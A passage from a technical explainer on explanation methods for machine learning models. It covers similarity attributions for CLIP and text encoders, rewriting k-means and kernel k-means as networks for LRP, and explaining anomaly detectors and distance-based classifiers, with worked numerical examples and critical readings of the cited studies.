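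The scores also suggest that CLIP penalises mismatches. In images with two named objects, relevance was positive between a name and its own object in 97.1% of cases, and negative between a name and the other object in 65.6%. About half of the worst failures involved scenes such as bathrooms and baseball fields, whose objects usually appear together. Training may never have required CLIP to tell such objects apart, since a caption that mentions one usually fits an image with both.

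### Predicting where people look

*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, published in August 2026, compares such scores with a classic eye-tracking result. When people hear "the boy will eat" while looking at a picture of a boy, a cake and some toys, they look at the cake before anyone mentions it. They don't do this after "the boy will move", because he could move any of the objects.

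The researchers ran integrated Jacobians on four CLIP models using the original 18 images. For each word position, they added up the scores of all the words up to that position, set negative totals to zero and scaled the rest to sum to 1. They compared the relevance of the target object with the average for the other objects.

Before the object's name, a verb like "eat" raised this preference for the target by 0.27 more than a verb like "move" did. At the name itself, the difference was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant. The human data show the same pattern. A baseline that used only CLIP's text encoder showed a weak, non-significant trend in the same direction.

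The result depends on how the researchers processed the scores. None of the four models showed a significant effect with the raw scores, and setting negative scores to zero worked best of the four options they tried. They also excluded a fifth model after finding that it gave the target negative relevance as soon as the verb appeared. In the tests by Moeller and colleagues, however, negative scores often marked real mismatches, so discarding them may suit this task but may not be a good general rule.

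Treating the scores as predictions is also a problem, because the derivative for "eat" can depend on "cake", which comes later in the sentence. The researchers encoded each complete sentence once, arguing that each word's vector in CLIP's text encoder depends only on earlier words, but the similarity score comes from an embedding of the whole sentence. This can't easily explain the whole difference between the verbs, since both versions of a sentence end with the same object. Encoding "the boy will eat" by itself would be a cleaner test.

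Even then, the match with human gaze would be evidence about CLIP more than about the explanation method. The paper acknowledges that the models may simply associate "eat" with cakes, and that the original human experiment can't rule this out for people either.

### Checking a model before using it on an archive

*Historical insights at scale* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2024) studied 359 editions of astronomy textbooks printed between 1472 and 1650. The books have about 76,000 pages, of which 9,793 contain numerical tables. Historians wanted to know which tables contain the same knowledge, but comparing them all by hand would take too long.

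The researchers trained a network to recognise single digits and combined its outputs into pairs of neighbouring digits, such as "12". They represented each page as a list of counts, mainly of these pairs, and used similar lists as a sign of similar tables. For this model, the dot product already divides the similarity exactly among the digit pairs. BiLRP adds the locations on the page, so it can show whether the model detected real digits or responded to something else.

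The preprint of the study, *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2023), describes the check on two matching tables, where BiLRP linked the same numbers even though they appeared in different places on the two pages. VGG-16, the general image network, gave the tables a similarly high score, but mostly because of their borders and other geometric shapes, a reason the score alone would not have revealed.

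The preprint concludes that a single pair of tables was enough to verify the model, which seems too strong. One pair can reveal a bad model, but it can't show that a good one works on thousands of pages in different typefaces. A test on 71 labelled pages gives better evidence. Grouping by digit pairs was 90% accurate when the model counted peaks in the network's output, compared with 64% for VGG-16. Counting peaks has no useful derivative, so BiLRP probably explained a simpler version that adds up the activations and was 81% accurate.

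An explanation can also reveal what a model ignores. Two versions of a table of the Sun's position, one for ancient times and one for the 16th century, contain the same numbers shifted by a few days. The model treats them as the same table, but the explanation's links between matching numbers show the shift. The historians could then decide whether the difference mattered. They later used the model to trace how such tables spread across Europe.

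### Which method to use

Nobody seems to have compared the two methods directly, so it is unclear which is more accurate. The text study didn't test integrated Jacobians, and the CLIP study didn't test BiLRP. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, a 2025 survey, contrasts how the methods are built. The noun-matching task would be a good place to start a comparison, since the correct pairs are known. For image-caption models, the captions with one changed object would be more informative than human boxes.

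Until someone runs these tests, the choice depends mostly on the model:

- For a text encoder with standard transformer layers, BiLRP is a sensible default. It has passed a test with known answers, needs no reference text and takes far fewer passes.
- For CLIP and other models with two different encoders, integrated Jacobians have much better evidence. BiLRP's product form doesn't require identical encoders, so it should work too, but it would need its own validation.
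- For a model with unusual layers or large biases, integrated Jacobians avoid the need to design new rules. The user should report the reference terms, try a second reference, and double $N$ to see whether the scores change.
- For a model that processes both inputs together, such as one whose caption and image attend to each other, neither product form applies. Removing features from both inputs still works for a few chosen pairs.

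If the user doesn't need to know which parts of the two inputs matched each other, ordinary LRP with one input held fixed is enough and takes much less computation. It makes sense to explain a sample of high, low and surprising similarities before relying on a model for a whole archive.

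## Rewriting a clustering model as a network to explain cluster membership

Similarity models are usually neural networks already, but many clustering models have no layers for LRP to work through. The best-known example is k-means, which divides a data set into $K$ clusters and represents each by its centre, the average of its members. It searches for centres that minimise the total squared distance from the points to their nearest centres, and assigns each point to the cluster whose centre is nearest. Someone who has clustered patients by gene activity may want to know which genes put a particular patient in cluster 3.

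Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019) answer such questions in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* by rewriting the trained clustering model as an equivalent network ("neuralizing" it) and running LRP on the result.

### From an assignment to a score

We can write membership in cluster $c$ as 1 inside the cluster and 0 outside. A small change to the features almost never changes this number, so its derivative is zero nearly everywhere. The number is also the same for a point deep inside the cluster and one at the edge.

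A score for cluster membership has to compare a point's distance to the cluster's centre with its distances to the other centres. A point 3 units from the centre is a clear member if every other centre is 10 units away, but it belongs to another cluster if that cluster's centre is only 2 units away.

In the first version of the paper, Kauffmann and colleagues start from a soft assignment, which gives each cluster a probability based on the squared distance to its centre $\mu_k$:

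$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(-\beta\,\lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2)}{\sum_{l}\exp(-\beta\,\lVert x-\mu_l\rVert^2)}.$$

The stiffness $\beta$ controls how sharply the probabilities change between clusters. As it grows, the nearest cluster's probability approaches 1, which gives ordinary k-means. The score to explain is the log-odds of membership,

$$f_c(x) = \log\frac{p_c(x)}{1-p_c(x)}.$$

It is zero when the evidence for and against membership is balanced, and it keeps growing after the probability has levelled off near 1.

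### The two-layer network

The two probabilities in the log-odds have the same denominator, which cancels. This leaves

$$f_c = -\log\sum_{k\neq c}\exp(-\beta h_k), \qquad h_k = \lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2 - \lVert x-\mu_c\rVert^2.$$

Each $h_k$ compares cluster $c$ with one rival, and is positive if the point is closer to $c$. Both squared distances contain $\lVert x\rVert^2$, which cancels too, so $h_k$ is linear in the features:

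$$h_k = 2(\mu_c-\mu_k)^\top x + \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2 - \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2.$$

The first layer of the network therefore has one linear neuron, or detector, for each rival cluster. The second layer combines the detector outputs with a soft minimum, a smooth version of the minimum. The smallest output largely determines the result, because a point belongs to $c$ only if it is closer to the centre of $c$ than to every rival centre. All the weights and biases are computed from the centres, so the network needs no training.

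The rewriting reproduces the log-odds exactly, but the sign of the log-odds doesn't always match the k-means assignment. If a point is almost equally far from three centres, each cluster has a probability of about 1/3, so even the nearest cluster has log-odds of about −0.69. In the 2021 revision of the paper, Kauffmann and colleagues use the ordinary minimum, $f_c = \min_{k\neq c} h_k$, which is positive exactly where k-means assigns the point to $c$. For a soft assignment with $\beta = 1$, this is the log of the ratio of $p_c$ to the largest rival probability.

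Suppose the centre of cluster $c$ is $(0,0)$, rival clusters A and B have centres $(4,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and the point is $(1,0)$. Its squared distances to the three centres are 1, 9 and 5, so the detectors are $h_A = 9-1 = 8$ and $h_B = 5-1 = 4$. With $\beta=1$, the soft minimum is $-\log(e^{-8}+e^{-4}) \approx 3.98$, slightly below the ordinary minimum of 4. The point belongs to cluster $c$ with a probability of about 0.98.

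### The backward rules

The pooling layer divides the score among the rivals with a rule that Kauffmann and colleagues call min-take-most:

$$R_k = \frac{\exp(-\beta h_k)}{\sum_{l\neq c}\exp(-\beta h_l)}\,f_c.$$

For the soft minimum, the rule follows from a Taylor expansion. Lowering every detector's output by the same amount lowers the soft minimum by that amount, so subtracting the score from every output gives a reference point where the score is zero. The slopes at this point are the same as at the original outputs, and they are the fractions in the rule. In the example, A gets 1.8% of the score, or 0.07, and B gets the remaining 3.91.

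The linear layer then divides each rival's relevance among the features. Gradient × Input fails here. B determines the score, and its detector is $h_B = -4x_2 + 4$. Since $x_2 = 0$, both features get zero and the bias accounts for the whole value of 4. The first version of the paper had the same problem because it measured contributions from the origin.

The revised version measures them from the midpoint between the two centres, $m_k = (\mu_c+\mu_k)/2$:

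$$R_i = \sum_{k\neq c}\frac{(x_i-m_{ik})\,w_{ik}}{\sum_{j}(x_j-m_{jk})\,w_{jk}}\,R_k, \qquad w_k = 2(\mu_c-\mu_k).$$

For B, the midpoint is $(0,1)$ and the weights are $(0,-4)$, so the contributions are $1\cdot 0 = 0$ and $(-1)\cdot(-4) = 4$. For A, they are 8 and 0. All of A's relevance goes to the first feature, and all of B's to the second.

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
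| Gradient × Input on B's detector | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × Input on the whole score | −0.14 | 0 | −0.14 |
| LRP, measured from the midpoints | 0.07 | 3.91 | 3.98 |

The midpoint result makes sense because B is the only serious competitor and it differs from $c$ only in the second feature, where the point has the same value as its own centre. It doesn't matter that this value is zero. If we moved all the centres and the point up by 10 in the second feature, the clustering and the midpoint scores would stay the same, but Gradient × Input on B's detector would give that feature −40 instead of 0.

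### Checking the choice of the midpoint

The midpoint is equally far from both centres, so $h_k$ is zero there and the contributions add up to $h_k$. However, this is true of every point on the boundary between the two clusters. The reason to prefer the midpoint becomes clear if we multiply out the contribution of one feature:

$$(x_i-m_{ik})\,w_{ik} = (x_i-\mu_{ik})^2 - (x_i-\mu_{ic})^2.$$

This is the difference between the squared distances in that feature alone, which is the feature's contribution to the k-means comparison. Other points on the boundary generally give a different result.

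For example, take centres $(0,0)$ and $(2,2)$, and the point $(1,-1)$, which belongs to the first cluster with $h = 10-2 = 8$. Its first feature is halfway between the centres, so that feature favours neither cluster. The midpoint rule gives the two features 0 and 8. If we instead measure from the nearest point on the boundary, $(2,0)$, each feature gets 4, including the first.

With two clusters, the scores are also the Shapley values relative to the midpoint. With more, each competing cluster has its own midpoint, so the explanation as a whole has no single reference point.

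The rule needs care when it is used to explain why a point does *not* belong to a cluster. For a member, every detector is at least as large as the score, so dividing by $h_k$ is safe. For a non-member, the score is negative and a detector close to zero can still receive relevance, so dividing by $h_k$ can produce huge positive and negative scores that cancel.

Some variants of k-means, including the kind studied in *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering* (2026), give each feature a weight. If all clusters share the same weights, the rewriting remains exact, and each feature's contribution is multiplied by its weight. With separate weights for each cluster, the squared terms would no longer cancel, so the detectors would not be linear.

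### Stiffness and the number of clusters

In the revised version, the stiffness affects only how the explanation divides the score among the rival clusters. The next table shows the example with the ordinary minimum, which gives a score of 4.

| Stiffness $\beta$ | Feature 1 (rival A) | Feature 2 (rival B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.08 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 3.93 |
| Very large | 0 | 4 |

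When $\beta$ is zero, a distant rival counts as much as a close one. When $\beta$ is very large, only the nearest rival counts, so a small movement of the point can change the explanation abruptly by making another rival the nearest. Kauffmann and colleagues recommend setting $\beta$ to 1 divided by the average score over the data set. This also makes the division independent of the units, because rescaling the data changes the score and $\beta$ in opposite directions. In their tests, this value was usually close to the best one, and other values mostly made the results only slightly worse.

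The explanation also depends on how many clusters there are and where they lie. If we add a rival centre at $(3,0)$ to the example and use the soft minimum with $\beta = 1$, the score falls from 3.98 to 2.68, and the relevances of the two features change from 0.07 and 3.91 to 1.96 and 0.72. The point and its own centre haven't moved, but the closest rival now differs in the first feature. A cluster explanation therefore shows what separates a point from the neighbouring clusters, which may not be what its members have most in common. If someone splits a large cluster in two, the explanations will mainly describe the difference between the halves.

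### Kernel k-means

The boundary between any two k-means clusters is flat, which is a poor fit for clusters with curved shapes. Kernel k-means allows curved boundaries by running k-means in a feature space defined by a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two points. For the common Gaussian kernel, Kauffmann and colleagues describe each cluster by several representative points $u_j$, called support vectors, and define the distance to cluster $k$ as a soft minimum over its support vectors:

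$$o_k(x) = -\frac1\tau\log\Big(\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{j\in C_k}\exp(-\tau\lVert x-u_j\rVert^2)\Big).$$

Here $C_k$ is the set of the cluster's support vectors, and $\tau$ is the kernel's width parameter. A point is close to a cluster if it is close to any of the cluster's support vectors.

Subtracting two such distances does not give a linear function. The solution is to compare individual support vectors first and pool the results afterwards, using the fact that

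$$\min_j a_j - \min_i b_i = \min_j \max_i\,(a_j-b_i).$$

The same identity holds for the soft versions, so the score becomes a network with four layers:

1. For every support vector $i$ of cluster $c$ and every support vector $j$ of a rival, a linear detector computes $\lVert x-u_j\rVert^2-\lVert x-u_i\rVert^2$.
2. A soft maximum over $i$ selects the closest support vectors of $c$.
3. A soft minimum over $j$ selects the closest support vectors of the rival.
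4. A minimum over the rivals selects the closest rival cluster.

The backward pass uses min-take-most for the minima, the same rule with the signs reversed for the maximum, and the midpoint rule for the detectors. A detector whose value is near zero may still receive relevance, in which case the midpoint rule would divide by a very small number. Kauffmann and colleagues reduce the relevance of such detectors in proportion to their values and discard the rest, so the final scores no longer add up exactly to the output.

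The network matches the distance defined above exactly, but it matches standard kernel k-means only if all the cluster centres have the same length in the kernel's feature space. The lengths are roughly equal when the clusters are equally spread out. The first version of the paper scaled the centres to length 1 and added a correction to each bias, so its network matches that variant of kernel k-means exactly.

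The network can also become large, because the number of detectors grows with the square of the number of support vectors per cluster. With 20 clusters, explaining one of them takes 1,900 detectors if each cluster has 10 support vectors, and 19 million if each has 1,000. Kauffmann and colleagues recommend using about 10 support vectors per cluster, or skipping the parts of the network that hardly affect the result.

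### Clustering on deep features

Image clustering usually uses a neural network's activations instead of pixels. The neuralized model is then that network with the detectors and the minimum added on top. LRP passes relevance through the minimum as before, then through everything below it as in an ordinary network.

Contributions to the detectors are measured from zero activation, not from the midpoint. A neuron with zero activation therefore gets no relevance, even if its inactivity distinguishes the image from those in a rival cluster. The detector's bias absorbs the relevance that the neuron would otherwise receive.

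Some deep clustering models avoid this because their detectors have no bias. SCAN, for example, trains a network to assign images to clusters without labels. It computes probabilities from dot products with cluster vectors, so each detector is the difference between two dot products. The log-odds of an ordinary classifier have the same form, which made the locomotive count as evidence against "passenger car". Models that use Student's t-distribution for their soft assignments have no equivalent rewriting.

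*Neuralized K-Means*, a proposed addition to the LRP software library Zennit, includes a layer for the rewriting and a tutorial on explaining deep clusters.

### The difference from a surrogate classifier

Earlier work on interpretable clustering trained decision trees on the cluster labels and explained the trees instead of the clustering model. Like the retrained SchNet, such a surrogate can closely match the original model's outputs and still work differently.

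Suppose two compact clusters have centres $(0,0)$ and $(4,4)$. A decision tree can separate them by testing only whether the first feature is below 2, so an explanation of the tree would assign no relevance to the second feature. K-means uses both features equally. Both models assign an unusual point at $(0,3)$ to the first cluster, but the neuralized k-means model gives the features scores of 16 and −8. The second feature is strong evidence against the assignment, which the tree's explanation would miss.

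The error can also go the other way, if a surrogate relies on an artefact that the clustering ignores.

Methods such as DBSCAN, which grows clusters through dense regions, and hierarchical clustering, which merges groups step by step, have no exact rewriting available. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest fitting the kernel k-means network to these methods' cluster assignments, since that network also works with distances between points. The fitted network is still a surrogate, though probably a closer one than a generic classifier. They don't report testing how well this works.

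Other recent methods explain a whole clustering instead of one point's membership. *Explainable cluster analysis* (2026) runs k-means many times on random subsets of the features and measures how much information each feature carries about the resulting labels, giving more weight to runs with compact, well-separated clusters. *Cluster LOCO* (2026) also scores each feature's contribution to the whole clustering, and describes feature-level interpretation of clusterings as relatively underdeveloped. These scores are useful for deciding which variables to measure, but they can't show why a particular patient is in cluster 3.

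### Tests on 16 clustering models

Kauffmann and colleagues tested the explanations by starting with an empty data point and adding its features one by one, the most relevant first. At each step, they checked whether the model assigned the point to its original cluster. They filled in missing features with plausible values drawn from a model of the data for tables and text, and set missing activations to zero for deep networks. They then plotted how often points were assigned to their original clusters as features were added. The score is the area under this curve, on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

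The table shows some of the results. "Squared features" ranks the features by their squared values and doesn't use the clustering model. The second-to-last column gives the best result of any competing method, including squared features and Integrated Gradients.

| Data and model | Clusters | Random order | Squared features | Best competitor | Neuralization and LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wines, k-means | 6 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
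| Hepatitis C data, k-means | 8 | 61.2 | 74.0 | 77.6 | 80.2 |
| Newsgroup messages, kernel k-means | 20 | 40.1 | 42.8 | 51.6 | 54.5 |
| Weekly sales, kernel k-means | 6 | 82.3 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| Photographs, SCAN | 10 | 58.7 | 68.5 | 75.7 | 85.8 |
| Photographs, SCAN | 100 | 38.7 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 55.4 |
| Photographs, SCAN | 1,000 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 23.4 |

Neuralization with LRP had the highest score for 14 of the 16 models, but many leads are small and the results don't include standard deviations. More worryingly, the squared-features method was the strongest competitor in 7 of the 16 cases. On standardised data, this method picks out the features with the most unusual values. Those features are also the hardest for the data model to fill in correctly, so part of the score probably reflects the data and the test procedure instead of the clustering.

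A comparison with the "nearest centroid" method is more informative. For each feature, that method takes the difference between the point's squared distances to the nearest rival centre and to its own centre, which is what the midpoint rule gives when the stiffness is very large. The full method scored between 1.7 and 4.0 points higher on the five k-means models, a gain that must come from considering more than one rival. On the wine data, the two methods performed equally with two clusters, where there is only one rival, and the full method outperformed nearest centroid as the number of clusters grew.

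With 1,000 SCAN clusters, the explanations were hardly better than a random order. The method performed best again when $\gamma$ in the convolutional layers was raised above the usual 0.1, but Kauffmann and colleagues found this by trying several values on the same test. Anyone explaining a model with very many clusters should therefore check both $\gamma$ and the stiffness.

An earlier removal test on handwritten digits was less favourable. Kauffmann and colleagues' method did better than Gradient × Input and squared gradients, but worse than two slower methods that first search for the nearest point where the score is zero. The test took its replacement pixels from that same point, which gave those two methods an advantage. It also used the older rule that measures from the origin, so it is weak evidence about the midpoint version.

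The digit experiment shows why it helps to keep the competing clusters separate. For a "3", the relevant pixels included two empty areas on the left that would turn the digit into an "8" if filled in. The relevance that passed through the detector for "5" was concentrated on the top of the digit. A user can therefore find out why an image is a "3" and not a "5" without running a new explanation.

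### Newsgroup messages

Kauffmann and colleagues also used kernel k-means to cluster messages from 20 internet newsgroups from around 1996. They represented each message as the average of its word vectors. Because averaging is linear, they could merge this step with the first layer of the neuralized model and obtain a score for each word.

The clusters agreed poorly with the newsgroups, with an adjusted Rand index of 32%. This index measures the agreement between two groupings and is about zero for random ones. The same type of model reached 45% when its clusters were fixed to the true newsgroups during training.

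The explanations suggested that some of the disagreements were reasonable. One cluster contained a message from a Windows group and another from a group for sale offers. Both discussed versions of software, and the relevant words included "version", "DOS" and "windows". Another cluster combined a message about Mercury's orbit with one from an atheism group, and the relevant words included "Einstein" and "atoms".

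Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the clusters are more meaningful than the index suggests. The first pair supports this, but the second is less convincing. The atheism message is about morals and mentions atoms only as a comparison, so the explanation suggests that the model grouped it by vocabulary rather than subject. Four selected messages also can't show how many of the other disagreements are reasonable. That would require reading the explanations for a random sample of them.

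### Clusters inside an image network

Clustering can also summarise what a layer of a neural network represents. Kauffmann and colleagues passed one image at a time through VGG-16 and treated the activations at each position of a layer as one data point. They grouped these points into eight clusters with k-means and explained each cluster in terms of the pixels. This replaces hundreds of feature maps with eight heat maps.

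For a drawing of a spiral, the clusters in the third block of layers corresponded to edges of particular colours and orientations. In the fourth block, colour mattered less and the clusters responded to the angle of the curve. For a painting of dogs playing poker, the third block had clusters for the green background and for fur, while the fifth had clusters for the lamp, a painting on the wall and the dogs. The dog cluster covered only the dogs' most distinctive parts and left out most of their fur.

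To test whether such clusters match real objects, Kauffmann and colleagues compared four clusters per image with hand-drawn outlines from the PASCAL VOC 2007 data set. They paired heat maps with outlines and measured the cosine similarity between them. Their method had the highest average similarity for every block except the fifth, where a version of NetDissect, which uses labelled examples of visual concepts, did better. On a typical image at that block, NetDissect scored 0.43, the cluster explanations 0.33, and heat maps of the most active feature maps 0.10.

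The match was closest in the lower blocks, probably because colour and texture cover an object more completely than the few distinctive parts the upper blocks respond to. NetDissect's smoother maps also fit solid outlines better than LRP's sparse ones, so its lead in the fifth block may come partly from how the two methods draw their maps.

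## Rewriting an anomaly detector as a network to explain its score

An anomaly detector usually learns only what normal data look like and scores how far a new point departs from them, so it has no competing clusters to compare the point with, as a clustering model does. If it flags a payment as suspicious, an investigator will want to know which details of the payment are unusual.

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as a point in a region where normal data have low probability. Labelled anomalies are rare and seldom cover everything that can go wrong, so most detectors learn from normal data alone. Four of them matter here:

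- **Kernel density estimation (KDE)** places a smooth bump, the kernel, on every training point and averages the bumps. A low average marks an anomaly.
- **A one-class support vector machine (SVM)** uses a weighted sum of such bumps on a small subset of the training points, called support vectors.
- **An autoencoder** is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The score is the squared difference between the input and the reconstruction.
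- **Deep SVDD** trains a network to place normal data close to a centre in its feature space. The score is the squared distance from that centre.

### Why the score must grow with distance

KDE and the one-class SVM output a similarity to the training data, which is a poor quantity to explain because it approaches zero as a point moves away. For example, with a single training point $u$ and the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\tau\lVert x-u\rVert^2)$, where $\tau = 0.1$, a point 10 units away has a similarity of about 0.00005, and a point 20 units away has a similarity of about $4\cdot10^{-18}$. Both are practically zero, although the second point is twice as far away. Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by $\tau$ gives the squared distances, 100 and 400.

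*Towards Explaining Anomalies* (Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon, 2018) defines a measure of outlierness as a function that is never negative and that, far from the data, grows like a power of the distance, at the same rate in every direction. It defines a measure of inlierness as a bounded function that falls to zero far from the data.

The definition excludes some common scores, such as the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian with a learned covariance. This score grows faster in directions where the training data vary little, and the 2018 paper rejects it for distorting the geometry of the input space. That is debatable, since a small deviation in a feature that hardly ever varies may be the most surprising thing about a point. Standardising the features before training also builds such weights into the distance, so the definition partly moves the choice of weights into the preprocessing.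 The choice can't be avoided, because features with a wide range can dominate the distances and hide anomalies, as Ruff and colleagues warn, and would dominate the explanations too.

### From kernels to a soft minimum

For KDE with $N$ training points $u_j$, the score becomes a network with two layers:

$$d_j = \lVert x-u_j\rVert^2, \qquad o(x) = -\frac1\tau\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_j \exp(-\tau d_j)\Big).$$

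The first layer computes the squared distances. The second combines them with a soft minimum, as in the neuralized clustering models, because a point is anomalous only if it is far from all the training data. For a one-class SVM, the learned weights $\alpha_j$, which add up to 1, replace $1/N$.

The backward pass also has two steps:

$$R_j = \frac{\exp(-\tau d_j)}{\sum_l \exp(-\tau d_l)}\,o(x), \qquad R_i = \sum_j \frac{(x_i-u_{ij})^2}{d_j}\,R_j.$$

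The first step applies the min-take-most rule from the clustering models, so the nearest training points get the largest shares. The second step divides each training point's relevance among the features in proportion to their squared differences. These squared differences are the terms of the squared distance, and a second-order Taylor expansion around the training point recovers each of them once. If the score is positive, no feature can get negative relevance, so no feature can appear in the explanation as evidence that the point is normal.

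### A worked example

Suppose the training data are $(0,1)$ and $(3,5)$, the new point is $(3,1)$ and $\tau = 0.1$. The average similarity is about 0.304, and the score is $-10\log 0.304 \approx 11.90$.

| | Training point (0,1) | Training point (3,5) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 9 | 16 |
| Similarity | 0.407 | 0.202 |
| Share of the score | 66.8% | 33.2% |
| Relevance | 7.95 | 3.95 |
| Feature that receives it | first | second |

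The new point differs from $(0,1)$ only in the first feature and from $(3,5)$ only in the second, so the first feature gets 7.95 and the second gets 3.95.

Some implementations sum the kernels instead of averaging them. This lowers the score by $\log(N)/\tau$, here 6.93, to 4.97. The feature contributions fall to 3.32 and 1.65, in the same proportions as before. The choice also determines what a score of zero means. The averaged score lies between the smallest and the mean squared distance, here 9 and 12.5, and reaches zero only if every training point coincides with $x$. The summed score lies below the smallest squared distance and can be negative. For the training point $(0,1)$, the averaged score is 6.14 and the summed score is −0.79. With 1,000 training points the two scores would differ by 69, so an explanation should make clear which one it uses.

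The rule above, which comes from a later paper, assigns the whole score. The 2018 rule replaces $o(x)$ in the first step with the smaller of $o(x)$ and $d_j$, so a training point at a squared distance of 9 receives at most its share of 9. The features then get 6.01 and 3.95, and 1.94 of the score stays unassigned. With summed kernels and equal weights, this cap has no effect because the score never exceeds any of the distances.

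Removing each feature from the distances in turn gives the opposite ranking to LRP. Without the first feature, the squared distances are 0 and 16, and the score falls from 11.90 to 5.09. Without the second, they are 9 and 0, and the score falls to 3.52. The new point differs from $(3,5)$ only in the second feature, but LRP assigns that feature less relevance because $(3,5)$ is further away than the other normal point. The LRP explanation describes how the new point differs from the nearest normal data, but not necessarily which change would make it normal.

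### Explaining why a point is normal

The 2018 paper recommends explaining why a point is normal by naming training points instead of features. A point is normal if it resembles any part of the training data, so the natural score is the sum of its weighted similarities to the training points, and each training point's relevance is its term in that sum. In the example, the weighted similarities are 0.203 and 0.101, so the score is 0.304.

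These are the same proportions as in the first step for outliers, but here the backward pass stops after that step. A point that coincides with a training point is at the top of the Gaussian bump, which looks the same in every direction, so no feature stands out as the reason for the match. A distant outlier is about equally far from all the training points, so listing them explains little, but the direction in which it departs from them is informative.

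The argument is most convincing at these two extremes. Both explanations may be useful for a point near the edge of the normal data, since the point can resemble certain training examples and still be unusual in one feature.

### Other detectors as networks

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff et al., 2020) extends the approach to other detectors, so the same kind of backward pass explains all of them.

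| Detector | Equivalent network | Distance measured from |
|---|---|---|
| KDE | Squared distances → soft minimum | Every training point |
| Autoencoder | Squared distance | The reconstruction |
| Deep one-class model, such as Deep SVDD | Linear and ReLU layers → linear layer → squared distance | The origin of the feature space |
| Average of the three | The three networks side by side → average | As above |

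For the autoencoder, the method treats the reconstruction as constant, so LRP doesn't propagate relevance back through the autoencoder's layers. Each pixel's relevance is its squared reconstruction error. If a stain in one corner of a picture causes reconstruction errors elsewhere, the relevance appears at those errors and not at the stain.

The deep model needs an extra argument, because its score squares the outputs of the last linear layer, and LRP has no rule for a square. Kauffmann and colleagues write the square as a sum of very many thin ReLU neurons with different thresholds $t$:

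$$a^2 = \int_0^{|a|} 2\,(|a|-t)\,dt.$$

Each of these neurons distributes its relevance in proportion to the same contributions, so LRP-0 works for the whole square. Dividing by a sum near zero doesn't cause the usual problem in this layer, because the relevance contains the square of that sum. LRP then continues through the lower layers as in a classifier.

This form requires the centre to be at the origin. We can shift any other centre to the origin by subtracting it in the last linear layer, but this adds a bias, which absorbs part of the relevance.

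The 2018 paper also covers the t-Student kernel $1/(a+d_j)$, which falls off more slowly than the Gaussian. With this kernel, the soft minimum is a harmonic mean, and the score again divides among the training points in proportion to their weighted similarities. The constant $a$ doesn't belong to any feature, so its share of the relevance doesn't reach the input.

### Tests of the one-class explanations

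In the 2018 paper, Kauffmann and colleagues first tested the explanations on pairs of pictures where they knew which half was abnormal. In the normal pairs, the left half showed a handwritten digit of one class, such as a zero, and the right half was blank. They trained a one-class SVM on these pairs, then made outliers with an extra digit in the right half. Some of these outliers also had the wrong digit in the left half.

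For the first kind, relevance fell mainly on the right half, as it should, while for the second it fell on both halves. A Gaussian with a separate variance for each pixel did equally well on the first kind but assigned little relevance to the wrong digit in the second, probably because the right half never varies in training, so the Gaussian magnifies any deviation there. The one-class SVM produced the expected result, but that result assumes equal changes in brightness are equally abnormal everywhere, as the definition of outlierness also requires.

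The second test removed pixels from small photographs (CIFAR-10) in order of relevance. Blanking a pixel can make a picture more anomalous, so the usual removal test doesn't work. Instead, the test set each removed pixel's differences from all the support vectors to zero, which guarantees that the picture ends up normal. The outlier score fell faster when relevance propagation ranked the pixels than when the ranking came from the squared gradient, the difference from the nearest support vector or an edge detector. However, the test favors relevance propagation over the edge detector and other methods that ignore the model, because it removes the same terms that relevance propagation uses to build its scores.

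Comparing the patches of a single image with one another can reveal local defects. The researchers trained a one-class SVM on an image's 7 × 7 pixel patches, added up the patch scores and explained the total. In a photograph of a grid, the explanation revealed a circle they had hidden in the pattern, which people couldn't see. In another picture, it marked a small defect but also some lamps, which were normal but just as rare.

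The same confusion of rare with harmful occurs in text. A one-class SVM trained on neutral online comments flagged a sarcastic insult, and the most relevant word was "fantastic", followed by "idiot". The model represents only which words are present, so it can't detect irony. "Fantastic" ranked first because neutral comments seldom use it. Words missing from the comment, such as "the" and "to", also got relevance because most normal comments contain them. Someone using these scores to find the motive for an attack could easily read too much into them.

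### Classifiers that compare distances

An ordinary support vector machine also uses kernels, but its support vectors belong to two classes. It computes

$$f(x) = \sum_j y_j\,\alpha_j\exp(-\tau\lVert x-u_j\rVert^2) + \theta,$$

where $y_j$ is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and $\theta$ is a bias. The sign of $f$ decides the class. The function has peaks and troughs near the support vectors, where its gradient often doesn't point towards the boundary between the classes.

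Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, replace $f$ with a score that has the same sign everywhere. Without the bias, it equals a difference between two outlier scores:

$$g(x) = o_-(x) - o_+(x).$$

Here $o_-$ and $o_+$ measure the point's distance from the negative and positive classes, using sums of weighted kernels. Their difference can be written as the same kind of network as in kernel k-means, with the two classes in place of two clusters. The network has the same decision boundary as the original SVM but a different output, so the explanation applies to $g$, not $f$.

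If $(0,1)$ in the earlier example is positive and $(3,5)$ is negative, with equal weights, then $g(3,1) = 16-9 = 7$. Relative to the midpoint between $(0,1)$ and $(3,5)$, the first feature contributes −9 and the second 16. The first feature was the main reason the point was anomalous, but here it counts against the predicted class.

A nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote among the $k$ nearest training points, which has no useful gradient. With $k=5$, the positive class wins exactly when the third-nearest positive point is closer to the input than the third-nearest negative point. The sign of the difference between their squared distances therefore gives the same decisions. Bley and colleagues spread the relevance over a few neighbours around the third so that the explanation doesn't depend on a single pair.

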